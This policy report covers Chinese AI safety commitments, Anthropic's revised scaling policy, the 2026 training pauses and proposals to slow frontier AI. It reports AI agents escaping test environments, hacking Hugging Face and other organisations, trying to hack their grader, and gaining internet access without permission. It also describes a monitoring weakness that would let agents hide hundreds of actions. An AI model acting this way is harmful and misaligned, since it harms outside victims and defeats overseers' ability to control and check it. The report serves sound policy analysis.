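| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack one's own models to find severe threats | Much the same |
| Transparency | Inform governments and the public about abilities, limits and risks | Much the same |
| Organisation | Set up internal structures for the security of frontier models | Much the same |
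| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive security requirements |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Take appropriate safety measures |
| Intolerable risk | Define thresholds and what to do if a model crosses them | No such thresholds |

The missing thresholds matter most, because a company that promises only to test a model can find a serious danger, report it and still release the model. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive while it was trying to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

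Government backing could still give the Chinese promises more weight than a private pledge. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance organised an industry pledge whose content later went into the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern holds, a company that ignores the 2024 commitments may later face a binding version of them.

So far the companies have disclosed little. In July 2025 the organisers restated the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Two of the three, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed at the Paris summit in February 2025. Compliance was patchy elsewhere too, but none of the twelve published company frameworks listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety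 Policies* is Chinese. The list includes South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, so distance from Silicon Valley doesn't explain the absence of Chinese companies.

Z.ai came closer in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline, when it published a framework with Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests should trigger precautions at a lower level of capability for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer can't recall open weights, see who uses them, stop someone from training the safeguards away or make others install a fix.

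How much lower depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can cope. Tse and colleagues adopt red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control, with "yellow lines" as early warnings. This fills the main gap in the December 2024 text. But their guidance is for open-weight developers in general, so it only partly fulfils Zhipu's promise to publish its own limits.

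They do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. That is a fair reading of the research so far, but it favours a company whose business depends on open weights.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its best-known figures are Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced it internationally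 in a newspaper article, though the Association doesn't list her.

Several of them had warned of severe AI risks for years. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". When Britain and the United States founded their institutes in November 2023, these experts saw a chance to create a Chinese one, and by late 2024 groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the role. With a network, the government did not have to choose between them.

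Fu wrote that the Association had government support, but nobody has established which ministry gave it. Singer and colleagues think that Beijing backed it mainly to have a voice in international talks outside the United Nations. The Association's design fits that view. In June 2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The Association's website was only in English, and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

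The Association doesn't test models. At its launch it called for early-warning thresholds for AI that could threaten humanity, and that July the organisers of the company commitments restated those commitments under its name. Even its role abroad is now less secure, because China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. Geopolitechs had suggested that such a body could displace the Association. Most of the Association's influence probably comes from its members, who test models and advise ministries under their own names.

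### What Xi and the party have said

The Communist Party's leadership made AI safety a goal in July 2024. The resolution of its Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, listing it alongside public dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks, but did not define the AI risks. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a provincial official wrote in the party's newspaper about controlling general-purpose models.

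More explicit warnings followed in 2025. In January Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). At a Politburo study session on AI in April, Xi Jinping spoke of unprecedented risks and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for better AI laws, policies, usage norms and ethical rules. This comes after a call in the same document to carry out the AI Plus programme in full, and the recommendations contain no requirement to test powerful models.

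In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, that this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. He had used the term in January about future technologies in general. She doubts that he meant it as Western researchers do. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal had defined human control much more broadly, to include people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

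Xi's speech can only partly explain China's safety measures, because officials and experts had already begun the work he endorsed. TC260 had written about loss of control almost two years earlier, and the agent guidelines came out two months before he spoke. His endorsement still matters because Chinese ministries look to the top leadership for direction. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems, and Framework 3.0 appeared two weeks later.

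### Testing for dangerous abilities

Most published Chinese safety tests come from institutes, many of them state-backed, rather than the companies that build the leading models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state support, published a risk framework and test results for frontier models with Concordia AI in July 2025. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A February 2026 update covered five kinds of risk. For cyberattacks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 harder scenarios and a method that pits an attacking AI against a defending one to find and repair weaknesses.

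Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has a frontier-risk benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). CAICT has added frontier risks and agents to its safety tests, and TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). Companies can register for CAICT's tests and receive a certificate, and CAICT publicises the results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). The tests are voluntary, so companies with the weakest safeguards can avoid them.

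Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors frontier models. According to its newsletter's headlines, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the headlines report, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

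Z.ai is the clearest example of a Chinese company changing a release because of a model's dangerous ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and used the delay to test it with vetted security partners, though no Chinese rule required any of these steps.

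However, the precaution lasted only two weeks, after which anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use their most capable hacking models. A two-week delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws that testers find, but doesn't help with flaws found later. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an expert at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, says that companies should not open-source dangerous abilities at all, because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals can.

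Supporters of open weights have a good example in Hugging Face's response to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, because the more restricted American models were less useful for the job. The arguments for and against open weights can both be right, since a model anyone can download helps both skilled security teams and attackers. Which group gains more depends mainly on how quickly security teams can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

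Other companies have disclosed less. ByteDance set up a safety department, and DeepSeek described how it stops agents from gaming their training rewards. Outsiders can't tell from these steps, or from Moonshot's limits on Kimi's hacking ability, whether a model crossed a danger threshold. Tests by foreign governments have provided some of the missing information. Britain's AI Security Institute found in August that Kimi K3 could get around the barriers of its test environment. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had released the weights (CAISI (2026)), which was too late to do more than warn users.

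Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai conference, concludes that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority, and that regulators still focus on content. This matches the record of the past two years. GLM-5.3 is one exception, and the framework that followed it suggests that Z.ai, at least, may be changing.

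### Why they commit, and what holds them back

The party's wish to control information explains the content rules very well but explains little of the work on severe harm, because a model can help design a pathogen without producing any politically sensitive text. To control content, the CAC already registers models and has a standards committee that can write tests, so Beijing could extend registration and testing to dangerous abilities fairly quickly.

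The evidence for international standing as a motive is strongest in the case of the Association, which launched in Paris, has an English website and has hardly any duties at home. This motive also fits the timing of official statements. A day after Framework 3.0 came out, and shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, the foreign ministry answered questions about American warnings by citing the document and calling for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026)). But a government that cared only about its image would not need a mandatory standard for agents, which mostly affects Chinese companies.

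Experts have influenced the language of policy more than its requirements. Yao and others signed statements about catastrophic risk in 2023, and TC260 adopted similar ideas the next year. They still work with Western scientists. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua joined a statement in London that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Not all official advisers share this urgency. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

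Imitation of Western companies best explains the wording of the December 2024 commitments, but it doesn't explain why the Chinese companies left out the thresholds that would have constrained them most. A simpler reason for signing is that it placed almost no burden on them.

Economic growth is the main pressure against stricter safety rules. The final version of the 2023 measures was less strict than the draft and gave development and safety equal weight, when Beijing wanted to revive the economy after the pandemic. Officials now have adoption targets under AI Plus but no comparable target for safety. Several people told Asia Society that American chip controls also undermine safety by leaving laboratories less compute for testing. The controls probably do have a small effect of this kind, but testing takes very little compute compared with training, and companies that want the controls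 lifted have an interest in making this argument.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes from Beijing's statements that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while the country's models lagged, and pay more attention to it now that those models are approaching the frontier. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, precautions weaken when competitors draw level. One reason for the shift may be that Chinese models have become dangerous enough to cause trouble at home. The hacking incidents of 2026 could instead explain it, since Framework 3.0 describes similar incidents and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

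Stronger language on safety has so far barely changed companies' incentives. A Chinese company can lose permission to operate a chatbot that gives politically unacceptable answers, but it faces no comparable penalty for releasing a model without testing whether the model can help build a weapon. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. The mandatory agent standard could be the first step if it makes developers prove they can stop an agent and lets regulators block developers that can't.

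## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the training pauses of 2026

American AI companies, like Chinese ones, mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to train or release. In 2023 Anthropic made the best-known pause pledge, promising to halt training or release if its safeguards fell short. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, but by the end of that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI had halted part of their training without being legally required to.

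### The pledge of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of a model if the model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it didn't yet know what safeguards more capable models would need.

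Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level. In October 2024 the company restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That wording made no exception for cases where Anthropic's rivals were less careful.

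The policy had some effect. In its post on the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons content. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so Anthropic did not have to choose between the pledge and its place in the market.

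### The new condition

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, it counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such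 a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

Neither promise is likely to apply often. The policy doesn't define a significant lead, and leads at the frontier rarely last more than a few months, so clear evidence that nobody else is close would be rare. The promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one competitor, American or Chinese, is careless. Anthropic promises less caution as its lead shrinks, which is in line with the 2013 race model.

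The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its announcement gives three more reasons:

- Capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory trials finished only after stronger models were available.
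- Washington had turned from safety towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to provide the highest safeguards. A RAND report called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and expected that it would need help from national security agencies.

Ambiguous test results justify acting early, as Anthropic did in doubtful cases, but they don't explain why a pause should depend on what rivals do. The problem with the highest safeguards is more serious, because keeping the pledge could have meant stopping indefinitely. But a pause pledge matters most when a safeguard is needed and nobody can build it yet. Anthropic dropped the pledge before its models reached the levels at which it expected this to happen.

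Much of the criticism was about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic insider who took significant responsibility for the change, pointed out that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. It conceded that readers could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that the policy's text had clearly presented it as unconditional, which made the change "massive".

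The 2024 wording supports the critic. Anthropic had reserved the right to change its promise but had not made the promise conditional. To use that right, it had to rewrite the policy publicly and accept the criticism. Under version 3.0, it can keep training without breaking any promise as long as a rival is close behind.

Version 3.0 does require more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge when it considers the risks high in absolute terms. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

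### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals had already made some of their safeguards depend on other companies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

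The clause in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser than OpenAI's. It recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind can therefore wait for others from the start, whereas OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after a rival's release.

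Each of these clauses is reasonable for a company that fears being the only careful one, but together they allow all three companies to lower their safeguards step by step, each citing the others. OpenAI's test of overall risk is the clearest restraint on this, but OpenAI applies the test itself. It also announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after finding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

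### What stopped between July and December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and four other services. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had caused it.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that let them execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, but Altman had spoken of a training pause by 30 July. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra*.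 Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations, and it later found a fourth case. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused part of its training for several weeks. The pause covered its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause.

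OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any internal use of them with tools. The pause has ended, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October.

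OpenAI used the 11 days for security work. At its direction, teams of agents tried to break out of its research systems and found ways to reach the internet, which the company closed. Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. It found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

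On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI withheld a new model from the public, which is different from halting training. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had begun to reach customers on 3 September.

Anthropic has announced the longest training delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and denied that any incident had prompted the decision. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that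 advance capabilities to safety-related projects.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models but kept selling its existing ones (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training any model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this waiting period as experimental.

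### Why the companies paused

Fear of another incident best explains OpenAI's pauses. Each pause came right after an escape, applied to the kind of work in which the escape had happened, and lasted while engineers strengthened the research systems. Altman called the July breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

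Google and Meta also had incidents, but neither is known to have paused training in response. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta reported a similar case in August. OpenAI's incident was larger, and Hugging Face had already made it public, so embarrassment and outside scrutiny probably contributed to OpenAI's pause as well.

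Staff pressure is clearest in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, since KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns. Some OpenAI employees had also signed a petition in July asking for government help in developing ways to slow AI. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the growth he expected in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. He resigned too late to influence the summer pauses, but before the November announcement.

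Before the July incident, federal officials had already shown that they could block or delay access to AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects such an intervention has a reason to act first. But those restrictions concerned access to finished models, and no official is known to have ordered a training pause.

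There is less evidence that the companies feared legal liability. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might seek damages. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating both companies. But neither company cited legal risk as its reason for pausing, and lawyers would probably advise against citing it.

Anthropic's November decision is harder to explain because no incident preceded it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A company could also present an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Yet Anthropic had already told prospective investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries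 legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

The November decision resembles the pledge Anthropic had dropped, since the company is holding back training until its safeguards are good enough. It made that decision without claiming a significant lead. But it hasn't committed to a published test for whether its safeguards are sufficient, so it can end the delay whenever it likes.

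### Did the pauses slow capabilities?

At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 index points a year, even a complete stop of a few weeks costs very little.

| Halt | Length | Growth of the frontier in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 42 days | 1.6 points |

The confidence interval for a single model is often more than four points wide, so all of these losses are too small for the index to detect. The real losses should also be smaller, because much of the companies' research continued. OpenAI wrote that its security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

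Both companies kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks every year and still progress about 1.8 times as fast as it did a year earlier.

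*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the six weeks "very substantial" and points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the commercial sacrifice could be real even if the effect on the national pace is small. The delay should become visible only in 2027, when the next model would have come out. Until then, Anthropic can use most of its computing power for other work, since pretraining probably takes only a small share of it by now.

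The 14-day wait probably slows research even less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model made their work 10% faster, they would lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting two weeks for it. The loss grows with the speed-up, so the wait would matter much more if models could do most of the research themselves.

The companies did get some security work done in return. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Outsiders can't judge how much safer the company has become without knowing how serious those vulnerabilities were.

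### Pressure to keep going

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Anthropic had itself kept Mythos from the public between February and June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

Anthropic's initial public offering added another kind of pressure. It raised $81 billion, the most on record, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. By the following week the shares had fallen below their offering price of $83.

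Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day the six-week delay was announced, WPXI reports. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indices at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. But it does suggest that the delay did not alarm investors.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but his own company waits only 14 days. UNN attributes the difference to investors' demands for fast releases. Another explanation, which follows from the reasoning in the February policy, is that a company loses much less of its lead when everyone has to wait than when it waits alone. Under either explanation, voluntary waits will be shorter than the ones companies recommend for the industry.

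Compute contracts create a longer-lasting pressure, because Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay for them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that sum is committed years ahead. The total is about eight times the company's reported annualised revenue in July and more than six times the proceeds of its share offering.

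OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work for weeks, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that investors' money keeps the companies from slowing down. A short pause is affordable because a company can use idle training chips to serve customers or run safety tests. A year-long pause would be much harder to finance, because customers and investors expect better models and the company would still have to pay for its chips.

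### Who inside a company can refuse

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that humans lose control of AI through a series of delegations, until nobody in an organisation can refuse. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still helps, with consequences for those who fail to act. Under this definition, a right to warn or to publish a report is not enough.

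They would ask every developer who inside the company can stop a training run or release, who outside it can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date, and a number that others can measure. The company must also say whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop.

Under Anthropic's written policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve. Since April the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Employees can report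 suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. But the reviewers can do no more than publish their criticism, and the policy does not give an employee who objects the power to halt a training run.

The pauses of 2026 show that company leaders can stop training when they want to, but not whether anyone could have stopped it against their wishes. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose a permanent supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. The supervisor could block a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would have more power than the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, who could inspect and warn but not stop anything.

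Such a supervisor would also need to learn of problems in time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May but didn't understand its wider significance until after an audit in July. The paper recommends that companies publish how long each new system took to build, how long independent experts took to check it, and a rule for which checks must be complete before the next step. It acknowledges that these numbers do not show that a system is safe and that companies will try to manipulate them.

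The paper supports the proposal by comparing it with fifty older institutions, from football referees to bank supervisors. It finds that almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The comparison makes the proposal plausible, but well-known institutions are more likely to have lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often such beginnings fail. The paper's Credit Suisse example is also a warning, because the Swiss regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed.

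For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who has the power to stop which activities. This would reveal little to competitors and need not slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic can already cite stops they have used. As of October, Rosenbacke's team had found no laboratory that described anyone outside the company who could order one.

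## The proposal to slow frontier development and the objection that China would catch up

The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Some people in the industry want a longer slowdown that covers every frontier developer. They call it pacing, which means letting capabilities grow, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The most common objection is that Chinese laboratories would use the time to catch up.

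### The letter and the essay

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP). Automated development here means AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI systems. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

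On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

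The evidence for the acceleration is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks show a new, faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. Both could be right if the gains are mostly in the kinds of work Anthropic tests. The break-in is well documented, but the botnet forecast has much weaker support. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he got from a test with the safeguards switched off to predicting a takeover of the internet.

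Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

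- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely.

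He also makes slowing down conditional on keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, because the lead gives them room to slow down. He therefore asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The Commerce Department restricted this use two months later.

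### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the essay, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators are supposed to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both training processes and finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Any later agreement to slow down would depend on them to detect anyone secretly racing ahead.

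By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. The worry is understandable, since an evaluator who moves between competitors could take secrets with them. But limiting access also weakens the promise where it matters most, because the methods a company most wants to hide are often the ones that make its models improve faster.

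Another problem is that evaluators may depend on the companies they evaluate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which opposes the plan, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator earning $200 million a year from a company has a strong reason not to offend it. METR, which Amodei names as a suitable evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points to personal and financial ties between METR's funders and Anthropic's leadership. The common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors would make them less dependent on any single company.

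In his November essay, Amodei said the White House Accord had advocated similar steps. The Accord's signatories promised an outside auditor or evaluator, but they did not promise to let one work inside the company permanently.

He now wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises other parts of his proposed law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block the training or use if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

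### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law makes it legally risky for American companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the companies' reasons. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train their next models more slowly or release them later, a court could treat that as limiting output. Executives can go to prison for such agreements, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

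Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

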